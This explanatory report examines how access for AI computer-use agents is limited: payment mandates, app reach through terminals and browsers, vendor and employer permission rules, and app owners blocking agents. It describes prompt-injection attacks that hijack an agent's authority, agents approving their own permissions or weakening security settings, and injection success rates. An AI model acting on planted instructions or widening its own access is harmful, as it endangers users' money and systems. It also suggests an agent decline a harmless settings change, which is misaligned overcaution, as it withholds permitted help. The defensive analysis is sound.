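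The security concerns may be valid even if the banks also have a commercial motive. What the banks do later will be better evidence of their main reason. If it is security, they should allow agents once agents can identify themselves and someone has accepted liability. They should also have little objection to transfers to the customer's own account at another bank, which are easier to trace than payments to strangers. A bank that let agents pay bills but not make those transfers would appear to be trying to keep customers from moving their deposits elsewhere.

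Apollo's economist offers a public-interest reason for concern. Banks fund loans with cheap deposits, so a mass movement of cash could affect the wider financial system. But customers can already move their money by hand, and it would be odd to protect lending by keeping such transfers inconvenient.

### A purchase with a signed limit

Some payment schemes let the user set limits on an agent in advance and record them in a form that others can check. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol relies on digital signatures. The user's device holds a secret key and uses it to sign a document. Anyone can then verify that the signature came from that key and that nobody has altered the document since.

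The protocol calls its signed documents mandates. Suppose a user wants a particular two-person tent for no more than £180 including delivery, from either of two named shops, by 6 p.m. on Friday. The user won't be available when the agent finds one. In the protocol's original design, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent turns the request into an intent mandate, which sets out the product, the price limit, the shops and the deadline.
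2. The user reads the mandate on a trusted screen and signs it, for example by unlocking the phone's key with a fingerprint.
3. On Thursday, the agent finds the tent at one of the shops for £164 plus £9 delivery. The shop puts the order and the £173 total in a cart mandate and signs it, which commits the shop to selling on those terms.
4. The agent asks the user's digital wallet for a means of payment. The wallet supplies a token in place of the card number, so the agent doesn't need to see the card details.
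5. The card network and the bank that issued the card receive a payment mandate. It shows that an agent was involved and that the user was not present.
6. The bank approves the payment, refuses it or asks the user to confirm. The signed documents remain available in case of a dispute.

If the user is present, they sign the final cart instead, which approves the exact order. If the user is absent and the shop isn't sure that the order matches the request, it can ask them to come back and confirm.

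If the shop adds £40 of insurance to this purchase, the total becomes £213, which is over the limit. Planted text on a web page could send the agent to a third shop, which is not on the list. The agent could also place the order on Saturday, which is too late. Ordinary software can catch all three errors by comparing numbers, names and dates, provided the mandate records them in a form the software can read.

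The mandate would still allow other mistakes. If the user forgot to specify a colour, the agent could buy an orange tent. If the mandate limited the price of each order but not the number of orders, the agent could buy two tents for £346, so a useful mandate also needs a limit on total spending.

A signature also proves what the user allowed, but it does not prevent a payment that goes beyond it. Somebody has to check the order against the user's limits and refuse it if it breaks them. Card networks are well placed to do this because every card payment passes through them. In April 2025, Mastercard and Visa both announced schemes that give an agent its own token, a substitute card number that the network can tie to one agent and to limits the user has chosen. The network can then decline a £213 payment that breaks those limits, even if the agent and the shop both accept it.

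Signed limits resolve most of the objection about unclear authorisation. The bank no longer has to guess whether the customer wanted a tent, and Moynihan's imagined customer could see why the money left and where it went. The limits also help with liability by showing who broke the agreed terms, although the law or a contract must still determine who pays. They make honest agents easier to identify, but they would not reassure a bank that is mainly worried about losing deposits.

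The rest of the system can still fail. In the *Whispers of Wealth* tests, an agent built on this protocol exposed another user's data.

A computer-use agent that clicks "Buy" in an ordinary checkout gets none of these benefits, because the shop receives a normal card payment with no mandate. To get them, the agent's maker would have to block that click and send the purchase through the payment scheme. Until more shops accept such schemes, the user can click "Buy" instead of the agent.

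### Four hard cases

Viewing a balance does not commit the user to anything, so this criterion gives no reason to forbid it. The remaining objections concern privacy and the login. A read-only data connection addresses the login objection better than a view-only tier does, because the connection has no payment button for the agent to press by mistake.

Filling a basket is also harmless in most shops, since the user owes nothing until they place the order. EU law requires the button that places an online order to say "order with obligation to pay" or something equally plain, and a consumer is not bound if the shop fails to do this. An agent's software could look for that button and stop before pressing it. The point of commitment is less clear where a site offers one-click purchases beside each product, and on an auction site a bid can commit the user without any basket.

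Cancelling a subscription should count as committing the user because it changes what the user and the company owe each other. That is a better test than whether the agent has created a new obligation. Someone who cancels a streaming service by mistake can usually rejoin the same day, but someone who cancels home insurance may have no cover when a pipe bursts. Companies also often make offers to customers who try to cancel, so an agent told to cancel a £10 monthly plan might accept a cheaper one that lasts a year. The user should approve the cancellation in advance and tell the agent to refuse any offers.

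Signing a lease commits the user, but a limit on payments would not stop an agent from doing it. A tenant who signs for a year at £1,200 a month commits to £14,400 of rent but may pay only a small deposit that day. The lease may also make the tenant responsible for repairs or restrict when they can leave. An agent can compare flats, fill in the application and point out unusual terms, but the tenant should read and sign the lease themselves.

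A block on banking applications wouldn't stop an agent from signing a lease. The agent could sign it on an electronic signature site in the browser, or possibly by replying "I accept" from the user's email account.

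## Terminals, browsers and settings: software that gives access to other software

Some software gives an agent access to the other programs on the computer. A terminal can start, change or delete most of them, a link in an email can open a browser, and the system settings determine what each program may do. To know whether blocking one application will work, the user therefore has to consider everything else the agent may use.

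### Reach and how to work it out

An agent's reach is everything it can affect, directly or through another application, given what it is allowed to use. To work it out, a user can list the allowed applications, then add every application that one of these can act on, for example by opening it, sending it data or changing its files. The user then repeats this for each application added, until there are none left to add.

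R₀ is the set of allowed applications, and each round forms Rₖ₊₁ by adding to Rₖ every application that an application in Rₖ can act on. Every round except the last adds at least one application, so on a computer with *n* applications, the process takes at most *n* rounds.

Blocking an application protects it only if it is outside the final set. The block stops the agent from operating the application's window, but it doesn't stop other programs from acting on the application.

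Suppose a computer has five applications, connected as follows:

- Mail can open the browser, when someone clicks a link.
- The browser can open mail, when someone clicks an email address.
- The password manager can open the browser at a saved website.
- The terminal can act on the other four, because typed commands can open programs and change or delete their files.
- Notes holds plain text and can't act on anything.

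The user has blocked the browser and the password manager, and approves the other three one at a time.

| Approved | Round 1 adds | Round 2 adds | Reach | Blocked applications still protected |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| **Notes** | Nothing | – | Notes | Browser, password manager |
| **Notes, mail** | Browser | Nothing | Notes, mail, browser | Password manager |
| **Notes, mail, terminal** | Browser, password manager | Nothing | All five | None |

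Approving mail adds two applications to the agent's reach, one of which the user had blocked. Approving the terminal adds the rest.

The connections can also change without any new approval. Suppose the user has approved only notes and mail, then installs the password manager's browser extension, which lets the browser act on the password manager. The first round still adds the browser, but the second now adds the password manager, so blocking the password manager directly is no longer enough. 1Password's Agentic Mode is an attempt to cut this connection.

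### A link that opens a blocked browser

Anthropic describes a real case like the one in the second row of the table. If Claude clicks a link in an email application, the link might open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic says it can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. In its desktop manual, Anthropic warns more generally that Claude may affect an application on the user's denied list through an allowed one.

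Claude can open a page but can't read it or click anything on it, which gives it much less control than it would have if it could operate the browser. But on some websites, opening a link is enough to trigger an action, such as confirming a subscription. An application is within an agent's reach if the agent can have some effect on it, even if the agent can't do everything there.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes a program's permissions, which cover what it can do to things it accesses directly, from its authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. If Alice may read a file and Bob may not, Bob still has the authority to read it as long as Alice sends him copies. The user needs to know an agent's authority, but a list of approved applications records only its permissions.

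Miller and Shapiro note that a calculation based only on connections can reliably rule out a risk but can't confirm one. An application outside the agent's reach is safe from it if the user has found every connection. One within reach may be safe too, depending on what the programs in between do. In the example, a terminal command could delete the password manager's encrypted file but probably couldn't read the passwords in it. This connection should therefore concern a user who worries about losing the passwords more than one who worries about theft.

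Miller and Shapiro complained in 2003 that ordinary operating systems let each program run with all of the user's authority. Solitaire needs only a window, the player's clicks and perhaps a file for the saved game, yet it could also search the user's email. Operating systems have since become stricter, for example with the Mac's Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, but many programs can still open each other and share files.

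### Removing tools from a coding agent

In *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026), a commercial coding agent listed every tool it had in one session and classified them by ten kinds of effect, such as writing a file or contacting a person. It had 143 tools, including a shell, which runs typed commands as a terminal does. For each effect, Takashita then worked out whether the agent could still produce it if the shell were the only tool left for that effect.

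The shell could still perform five of the ten actions: writing files, starting programs, using the network, changing the code repository, and reading secrets stored in the session's environment. It lacked the credentials for the other five, which were changing an outside service, publishing something, contacting a person, starting another agent, and scheduling a later action.

Removing only the shell would have achieved even less. It would have stopped the agent from reading secrets, but the agent had another tool for each of the other nine effects.

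This was a single session, and the agent classified the tools from their descriptions. Its software could also require approval for individual actions, which the count does not reflect. The result still suggests that withholding credentials limits an agent more reliably than removing tools does.

Takashita also tested two ways of checking a trading application for security holes. One searched the code for forbidden terms, much as a blocklist would. The other traced which parts of the program could call which others, much like the calculation of reach. Takashita planted eight holes. The search found two of them, and the tracing found all eight. For example, the search missed a forbidden order when the program placed it through an intermediate step.

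The same person built the tracing program and planted the holes, so the perfect score is weak evidence. When Takashita first ran it on a second application, it found only three of the eleven routes to dangerous functions. It missed the rest because it couldn't detect some kinds of connection. A user who works out by hand what an agent can reach will have the same problem, since few people know every way the programs on their computer can affect each other.

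### The confused deputy

An outsider with no access to the computer can still take advantage of an agent's access. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program that has authority and is led to use it on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When one customer named that file as the place for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records, even though the customer had no permission to change them.

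Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file. He rejects the idea of making the compiler refuse the billing file by name, because the directory held other sensitive files and someone might have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Refusing the whole directory would stop people with a legitimate reason to write there.

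Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) limits the problem to cases where the agent has access to something that the user giving the command does not. In one example, an employee with no right to see the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to look up the figures. A computer-use agent on someone's desktop usually doesn't fit this definition when it obeys its user, because it works with the user's own rights.

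It does fit when the instruction comes from somebody else. A stranger who emails the user has no right to open the user's files, but the agent that reads the email may have that right. If the email contains a prompt injection and the agent follows it, the agent uses the user's authority on the stranger's behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as untrusted content that borrows a person's authority. It also notes that an inbox is both something the agent needs permission to read and a possible source of hostile instructions.

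With a better design, Hardy's compiler could have kept its two sources of authority separate. A language model can't do this reliably, so David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, an agent would have no access to the terminal while it read a stranger's email.

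Applied literally, the rule would make an agent nearly useless for email. A stranger has no rights on the user's computer, so the agent couldn't even file a stranger's message. A looser version would let the agent read and summarise messages but require the user's approval for anything else while a stranger's text was still in its context.

Users can also apply Hardy's idea themselves. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways of copying a file on the command line. In one, the copying program receives the names of two files, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In the other, the shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs no other access. Similarly, a user who wants help with one document can attach it to the conversation instead of approving Finder.

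### Two answers on terminals

The terminal gives an agent access to more than any other application in the example. OpenAI and Anthropic both let their coding agents run shell commands. For the terminal application on the screen, OpenAI blocks control entirely, while Anthropic allows clicks but not typing and warns that approving the application is equivalent to granting shell access.

OpenAI is concerned that Codex could bypass its security policies by automating a terminal. Commands in a terminal window would run as if the user had typed them, outside the sandbox and approval settings that apply to Codex's own command tool.

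The block doesn't limit Codex much, because Codex can run most commands anyway. The protection also doesn't depend on whether the user reads or understands a prompt. The main drawback is that Codex can't see what is already in the user's terminal, so if a command has failed there, the user has to copy the error message into the conversation. Codex also can't use the terminal window to test a program that runs inside it.

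Anthropic's approach preserves more of this usefulness because Claude can still read a long error message, scroll back to where the problem began and click a button in a code editor. Claude is not allowed to type there, so it must issue written commands through its dedicated tool, which Anthropic runs in a sandbox.

The warning is useful even for an agent that can't type, because a click can also have large effects. Many code editors have a button that runs whatever program is open, and Anthropic puts editors in the same category as terminals. OpenAI mentions only terminal applications, so it is unclear whether its block covers editors. Anthropic argues for a warning instead of a block because the user can judge whether the task is worth the access. A programmer probably can, but someone who doesn't know what a shell is learns little from the warning, and people approve most prompts anyway.

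OpenAI's block is the better default for most people, since they lose almost nothing and don't have to make a technical judgement. For programmers, a view-only tier would be a reasonable compromise. The agent could read error messages but not press anything, although it would still see any passwords or planted instructions in the window.

Both companies' rules still let the agent use a shell, which affects its reach more than the terminal window does. Suppose the agent in the example has a command tool instead of the terminal, and a sandbox confines that tool to one project folder with no network connection. The agent can't use the tool to act on any of the other four applications. Without the sandbox, it could use the tool to act on all four, even if the vendor had blocked the terminal window.

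### Browsers and file managers

A browser usually gives less access to the computer than a terminal does, but more access to everything outside it. The example counts the browser as one application, but the user may be signed in to dozens of services there, which could include a cloud provider whose website has a button for deleting a company's database.

An agent's reach through a browser depends on the accounts that browser is signed in to. Anthropic gives the browser built into Claude's desktop app a clean profile, with none of the user's saved logins or history, and recommends it for sites that don't need to identify the user. The Chrome extension shares the logins in the user's own browser. A user can also sign in to sites in the built-in browser, but each sign-in adds only one account to those the agent can reach.

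File managers are harder to limit. On a Mac, Claude needs approval for Finder before it can click the desktop or the Dock, the row of icons for opening applications. A user who wants Claude to click one icon must therefore give it access to every file.

While Claude works, Anthropic hides the applications that the user hasn't approved. This keeps Claude from seeing them or clicking in them by accident, but it doesn't stop programs from interacting with each other.

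### Why an agent should not control its own permissions

An agent that can answer its own approval prompts has no real limit on its reach, because each answer can add another application to those it started with. The prompts are meant to find out what the user wants, and the agent's own answers provide no information about that, however well the agent behaves.

Reviewing an agent's permissions one at a time can miss this problem. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) uses the term "gatekeeping" for the case in which an agent can't open sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it. This matters most when several agents work together. A rule that stops an agent from approving its own requests should also stop it from approving those of another agent that it started or can influence.

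Vendors try to keep these decisions away from the model. In Claude Code, the software enforces the permission rules. Anthropic says that instructions in a prompt affect what Claude tries to do but not what the software allows, and that rules denying an action apply in every permission mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. The terminal version also leaves its own window out of Claude's screenshots, so that prompts there can't influence the model. It reserves the Esc key for stopping Claude, so that a prompt injection can't use the key to dismiss a dialog.

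The user can weaken some of these protections. The mode that skips prompts also skips them for changes to certain protected folders. Anthropic advises using this mode only in isolated environments.

Hardware can provide a stronger separation. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a research system with three levels of privilege. A trusted monitor runs at the highest level, the software that enforces the user's policy runs at the middle level, and the agents and their language model run at the lowest. The processor prevents anything at the lowest level from tampering with the memory of the levels above. A manipulated agent can still request a forbidden action, but it can't rewrite the policy. Claude and Codex, which operate applications in the user's own session, rely more on the vendor's software to separate the agent from its rules.

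The argument for keeping agents away from administrator prompts is different, because these prompts protect the computer even if the agent's own permissions stay the same. An ordinary user account can't change some parts of the system or affect other people's accounts. An agent that can authenticate as an administrator is free of those limits, and a program it installs may keep running long after the task ends. OpenAI prevents Codex from authenticating as an administrator. This is only a small inconvenience, since the user can type the password when a task needs it.

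Security settings are dangerous because changing them can give other people or programs access to the computer. If an agent turns off the firewall to fix a connection problem, the connection may start working and the user may consider the job finished, but the computer stays exposed until someone notices. Privacy prompts carry a similar risk, because one click can give another program lasting access to the screen or microphone.

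A program receives the same click whether the agent is following the user or a planted instruction. Users might object that the computer is theirs and that they told the agent to make the change, but the agent's click doesn't show that they did. If the user clicks instead, there is no doubt that the user chose the change.

This argument doesn't apply to an agent that gives up access. Takashita mentions Progent, a research system that can narrow an agent's permissions without approval but can't widen them. A desktop agent could safely shorten its own list of applications without approval, for example by removing the mail program once it has finished with the inbox. It should not be able to narrow other programs' permissions, since removing a backup program's access to the disk could be disastrous.

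### A request to change a harmless setting

None of these arguments gives an agent a reason to refuse when a user with poor eyesight asks it to make the text on a Mac larger. The change doesn't widen the agent's permissions, need an administrator's password or weaken any protection, and the user can see the result and reverse it.

The text size control is in System Settings, which also contains the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions. Blocking the application would prevent a useful and harmless change. Approving it through Anthropic's prompt would allow the change, but would also give the agent access to the rest of System Settings.

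OpenAI lists changing an application's settings among the good uses of Codex, but tells users to stay present when the settings involve accounts, security, privacy, networks, payments or credentials. This division is sensible, but for many of these settings it depends on the user watching. OpenWork rules out only the system's permission settings. That is closer to what the argument supports, though the firewall and screen lock settings should be ruled out too.

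Such a rule works only if the software can recognise which settings page is open, and the page names can be confusing. A Mac has two pages called Accessibility. One includes the text size setting, and the other, under Privacy & Security, determines which programs can control the computer.

Some changes that sound harmless also carry risks. A user tired of typing a password might ask the agent to stop the screen from locking, which would let anyone nearby use the computer. Changing the default browser affects which browser opens when the agent clicks a link in an email. If the new browser is signed in to the user's accounts and the old one wasn't, the agent gains access to those accounts without any new approval.

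It would be safer for a vendor to list the settings an agent may change, such as text size, wallpaper and volume, and leave the others to the user. Until a vendor does this, the agent can explain where to find the text size setting and let the user change it.

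## Who decides what goes on a list, and how lists change

Six kinds of party can keep a computer-use agent out of an application: the agent's vendor, the user, the user's employer, the owner of the application or website, the maker of the operating system, and public authorities such as courts and regulators. None of them can grant access alone. If a bookkeeper wants an agent to check a company's bank statements, the vendor has to let it open banking sites, the company has to allow that, and the bank has to let the agent in. These parties have different information and interests, so they often disagree.

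### The vendor, and Anthropic's changing list

A vendor knows how its agent fails because it attacks the agent in tests and users report problems. It knows much less about what software a particular user has, or how much harm a mistake would do to that user. It wants to sell a useful agent and avoid embarrassing failures. These aims conflict most over financial sites, where people have tedious work to delegate but could lose a lot of money. The vendor can block an application for every customer with one update and lift the block with another.

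Anthropic has loosened its restriction on financial sites. When it began testing its Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, it blocked financial, adult and pirated-content sites, according to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. By mid-2026 it still blocked adult and pirated content, but Claude could open a financial site if the user gave permission.

Another rule seems to have become stricter. In the pilot, Claude asked the user before making a purchase, but under Anthropic's current permissions guide, it may not make purchases in the extension even if the user agrees. Together, the changes suggest that Anthropic went from keeping Claude away from financial sites to letting it view them but not spend money. That would be sensible, since viewing a site doesn't commit the user to anything.

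Anthropic gives no reason for the change on its safety page. Its announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, says that better defences against prompt injection gave the company the confidence to offer the extension to all paying customers. That confidence may also explain the new rule for financial sites, but the announcement doesn't mention those sites, and customers may simply have asked for access to them.

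### Anthropic's injection figures

The success rates that Anthropic has published for injection attacks are much lower now than in 2025, but they come from different tests.

| Published | Model | Attacks | Safeguards | Success rate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| **August 2025** | Not stated | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | None | 23.6% |
| **August 2025** | Not stated | Same 123 cases | The pilot's new defences | 11.2% |
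| **Undated** | Opus 4.8 | Combination of known effective techniques | Current ones | Under 0.08% |
| **2026** | Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | None | 17.6% |
| **2026** | Opus 4.5 | Same stronger attacks | Best available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| **2026** | Opus 5 | Same stronger attacks | None | 3.8% |
| **2026** | Opus 5 | Same stronger attacks | Probes and action check | 0% |
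| **2026** | Fable 5 | Same stronger attacks | Probes and action check | 0.3% |

The probes scan web content for planted instructions before Claude acts on it. The action check compares what Claude is about to do with what the user asked for.

The model, the attacks and the safeguards all changed between the test that gave 11.2% and the one that gave under 0.08%, so the figures can't show how much each change contributed, or that Claude became 140 times safer. The 2026 figures also count only attacks that reached the model, leaving out those where Claude never opened the malicious content. Since November 2025, Anthropic has replaced the model that judges whether an attack succeeded, and the tested models now reason before they act.

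With safeguards, Opus 4.5 had a 16.7% failure rate on stronger attacks than those used in the pilot, for which Anthropic reported a rate of 11.2%. Because the attacks differed, the higher rate doesn't show that Claude became easier to manipulate.

Comparisons within one test are more informative. On the stronger attacks, the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5, and adding the probes and the action check reduced it to zero. Anthropic also reports that no attack on the test it first developed for the pilot succeeds against its newest models, even without those safeguards, so it has retired that test. This is good evidence of improvement against known attacks, though Anthropic warns that new ones may succeed.

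All these figures concern prompt injection. They don't measure how often Claude misreads a bank statement or exceeds its instructions, so they can justify only part of a decision to unblock financial sites. Anthropic could make such decisions easier to judge by publishing the results it requires before it removes a block.

### What users know and prefer

Users know what they want done and which of their accounts matter most, but they often don't know what an application gives access to. They want the agent to finish its work without constant questions. They can usually tighten the vendor's limits by refusing an application, but can't loosen them, although they can switch to another vendor.

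Surveys suggest that no single list would suit everyone. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a 2025 user study, asked each participant 20 questions about what data an agent could have. Five questions included data that the task didn't need, to test how mistakes or manipulation would affect the answers. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which appears to summarise the same study, 203 participants in the United States imagined a personal AI assistant in 2049 that could help with things such as travel, banking and home security. For each combination of data and application, they chose whether to always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share.

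Few combinations got the same answer from nearly everyone. Each person's answers also varied with the context. Someone might share their location with one application but not another. *PrivacySIM* concludes that permissions should depend on the person and the context rather than follow a global default.

That conclusion is stronger for privacy than for security. People can reasonably differ about who may know their location, but a terminal gives an agent the same power over a computer whatever the owner prefers. The participants also answered questions about an imaginary future and had nothing at stake. The questions were about what data they would share, not which applications they would let an agent click in.

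*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combined interviews with a follow-up survey of software practitioners. Their decisions about what to let an agent do depended on the scope of the permission, the risk, the task and the environment. They also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. How closely they watched the agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how tired they were and how much time they had.

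These practitioners seem to use much the same criteria as those behind a careful list, but they apply them to a particular action in a particular place. The same person might let an agent delete files in a test folder but not on a live server, and a single rule for the file manager can't cover both cases. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep the limits in place when the agent changes its plan.

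*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three ways for users to express their preferences, using a simulated day in which an assistant took 18 actions involving an inbox, a calendar and a trip. One group of participants allowed or denied each action. Another let the assistant do whatever it judged to fit the request and ask when it was unsure. The third set standing rules before the day began.

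A list of denied applications is a standing rule of this kind. Users can write it when they have time to think, instead of answering a prompt while they are tired or busy, but they have to anticipate the problem.

### Employers, and how OpenAI's rules resolve conflicts

An employer knows which systems hold customers' data and what its contracts and the law require, but it may know little about what each employee needs an agent to do. It wants the work done faster but also has to account for it afterwards. eWEEK's *OpenAI Codex Superapp Raises Enterprise Security Questions* (2026) describes the issue for companies as whether they can ensure that an agent's actions are "governed, logged, approved, and reversed". Employers have more power than individual users because they can impose rules on every employee's work account.

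OpenAI lets an administrator set a default for desktop applications in its product for large organisations, either "Allow" or "Block", and then add exceptions. The exceptions form an allowlist if the default is "Block" and a blocklist if it is "Allow".

The rules identify applications by more than a filename, so a malicious program can't get past them just by taking the filename of an approved one. On a Mac, the administrator enters the application's bundle identifier, a unique name that its developer assigns. Applications packaged for Windows have a similar identifier. For other Windows programs, the rule uses the product's details and its publisher, which the software verifies from a digital signature. The administrator can also specify one program within the product.

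If several rules match, "Block" wins. Suppose an accounting firm sets the default to "Block". One administrator allows a whole suite of Windows accounting programs, and another later blocks the payment program in that suite. An employee then asks Codex to use three programs:

| Program | Matching rules | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Invoicing program in the suite** | Allow the suite | Available, if the employee also approves it |
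| **Payment program in the suite** | Allow the suite; block the payment program | Blocked |
| **Photo editor** | None | Blocked by default |

The employee can't override either block by approving the program. Codex still has to get the employee's approval for the invoicing program, because the administrators' permission doesn't replace it.

"Block" overrides "Allow," regardless of the order in which the administrators added the rules. This is a safe way to resolve conflicts, because a broad permission can't accidentally cancel a specific prohibition. But the firm also can't block the whole suite and make an exception for invoicing, because both rules would match the invoicing program. It would have to delete the rule blocking the suite, rely on the default to block it instead, and allow only the invoicing program.

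The prohibition may not apply, however, if a firm has several policies for different groups. The software processes these policies from top to bottom. If one that applies to the employee has the setting "Stops after match", the software skips every policy below it, including the baseline for the whole firm. Suppose the baseline blocks the payment program, but a higher policy for the finance team allows the suite and stops there. The finance team can then use Codex with the payment program. OpenAI tells administrators to preview the result for an affected user before they save a change.

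Website rules can be more precise. An administrator can allow a site but block uploads to it, so Codex can read a supplier's catalogue without sending the supplier any files.

Changing a rule doesn't always undo what employees have already done. On Macs, an administrator can stop employees from turning on locked use, a setting that lets Codex work after the screen has locked. According to OpenAI, this restriction doesn't affect anyone who had already turned locked use on.

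### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

A website's owner knows which buttons commit a customer to something and what fraud looks like on the site, but it can't see what the customer asked the agent to do. It wants to prevent fraud, but also to keep its customers' attention and its control over how they shop. It can try to detect and block agents, forbid them in its terms of service, or sue. Several large US banks have blocked agents from customers' accounts, and Amazon has both blocked agents and gone to court.

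The court case concerns Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant that Perplexity released in 2025. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Comet used the store anyway, without sending the label that would have identified it as an agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

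The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August. The main question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers when a customer uses the assistant. Comet runs on the customer's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon argued that the assistant acts autonomously under the direction of those servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details without Apple becoming the shopper.

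In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) wrote for the court that the customer accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court also worried that under Amazon's interpretation, customers could face criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

Smith ruled narrowly and left open whether a company could be responsible under other laws or for an agent it controlled more closely. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

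Amazon has now turned to those terms. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

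The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. The court's finding that the customer is the one using Amazon makes it easier to argue that the customer broke the contract. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

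### The Doubao phone

In China, owners have refused an agent on a much larger scale. In December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, previewed its Doubao phone assistant, a computer-use agent, on ZTE's Nubia M153 phone. Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment application, was logging them out with a warning about an abnormal login environment (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025, *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*). Banking applications also blocked the assistant, and Caixin Global (2025) reported that the restrictions spread to the shopping site Taobao, the payment service Alipay and the game Honor of Kings. Tencent said it had taken no specific action and that existing security controls might have caused the problem.

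ByteDance tried a more orderly approach when it released a consumer version in September 2026. It published a protocol that lets developers refuse the assistant, and gave them 30 days' notice before giving the assistant access to other companies' applications. By the end of that period on 14 October, developers had refused it access to 151 applications, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*. These included 65 linked to Tencent and 23 linked to Alibaba. ByteDance updates the list every Wednesday, and on 19 October FintecDaily's *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026) put the total at 155.

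Refusal under the protocol has milder effects than the earlier logouts. 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* explains that people can still install these applications and use them by hand, but the assistant can't read their screens or tap in them. But the protocol may not have ended the logouts. Some users of the new phone reported on 24 September that Honor of Kings had forced them out, and nobody has confirmed why.

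The protocol is a blocklist that application owners fill in themselves. If a developer does nothing, ByteDance treats the application as open to the assistant. This suits ByteDance, since a small developer may never hear of the protocol and so never opt out. An allowlist would protect such developers better, but the assistant could do very little until thousands of developers had opted in.

Owners can also set permissions by page and by intended action. 罗 (2026) reports in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名* that they can prohibit only screenshots, simulated input or changes to content. A bank could let the assistant read a balance but not use the transfer page. An agent's vendor would struggle to write such a rule for every bank, whereas the bank already knows what each page does.

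### Security and competition as motives

The owners' security concerns are plausible. An official at a Chinese city bank that refused Doubao told reporters that the bank worried about the safety of customers' money, leaks of sensitive data and who would be responsible for mistakes. According to FintecDaily, the official added that screen capture can pick up pop-up messages and private chats unrelated to the task. Lawfare reports that banks couldn't distinguish the assistant's actions from the user's.

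Amazon makes similar complaints about Muse, saying that it doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them, because they go into secure storage. Muse may be using a form of brokered login, in which case both descriptions could be accurate.

But Amazon's security evidence in the Perplexity case was weak. Only one of the risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. The court also called the security argument weak, though the case was at an early stage and the court was considering Comet, not agents in general.

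Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue, because targeted advertisements don't work if no person sees them. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* reports that one of Amazon's own agents, Buy for Me, completes purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's application. Amazon therefore can't object in principle to agents shopping at other companies' stores, though it says they should operate openly and respect a store's decision to refuse them.

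Amazon's request that agents identify themselves is reasonable on security grounds. But Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out before Comet was released, so identifying itself would only have got Comet blocked. If Amazon's main concern were security, it could offer access to agents that identify themselves and meet a published standard. PYMNTS reports that Amazon has signalled it is open to working with outside agents in future.

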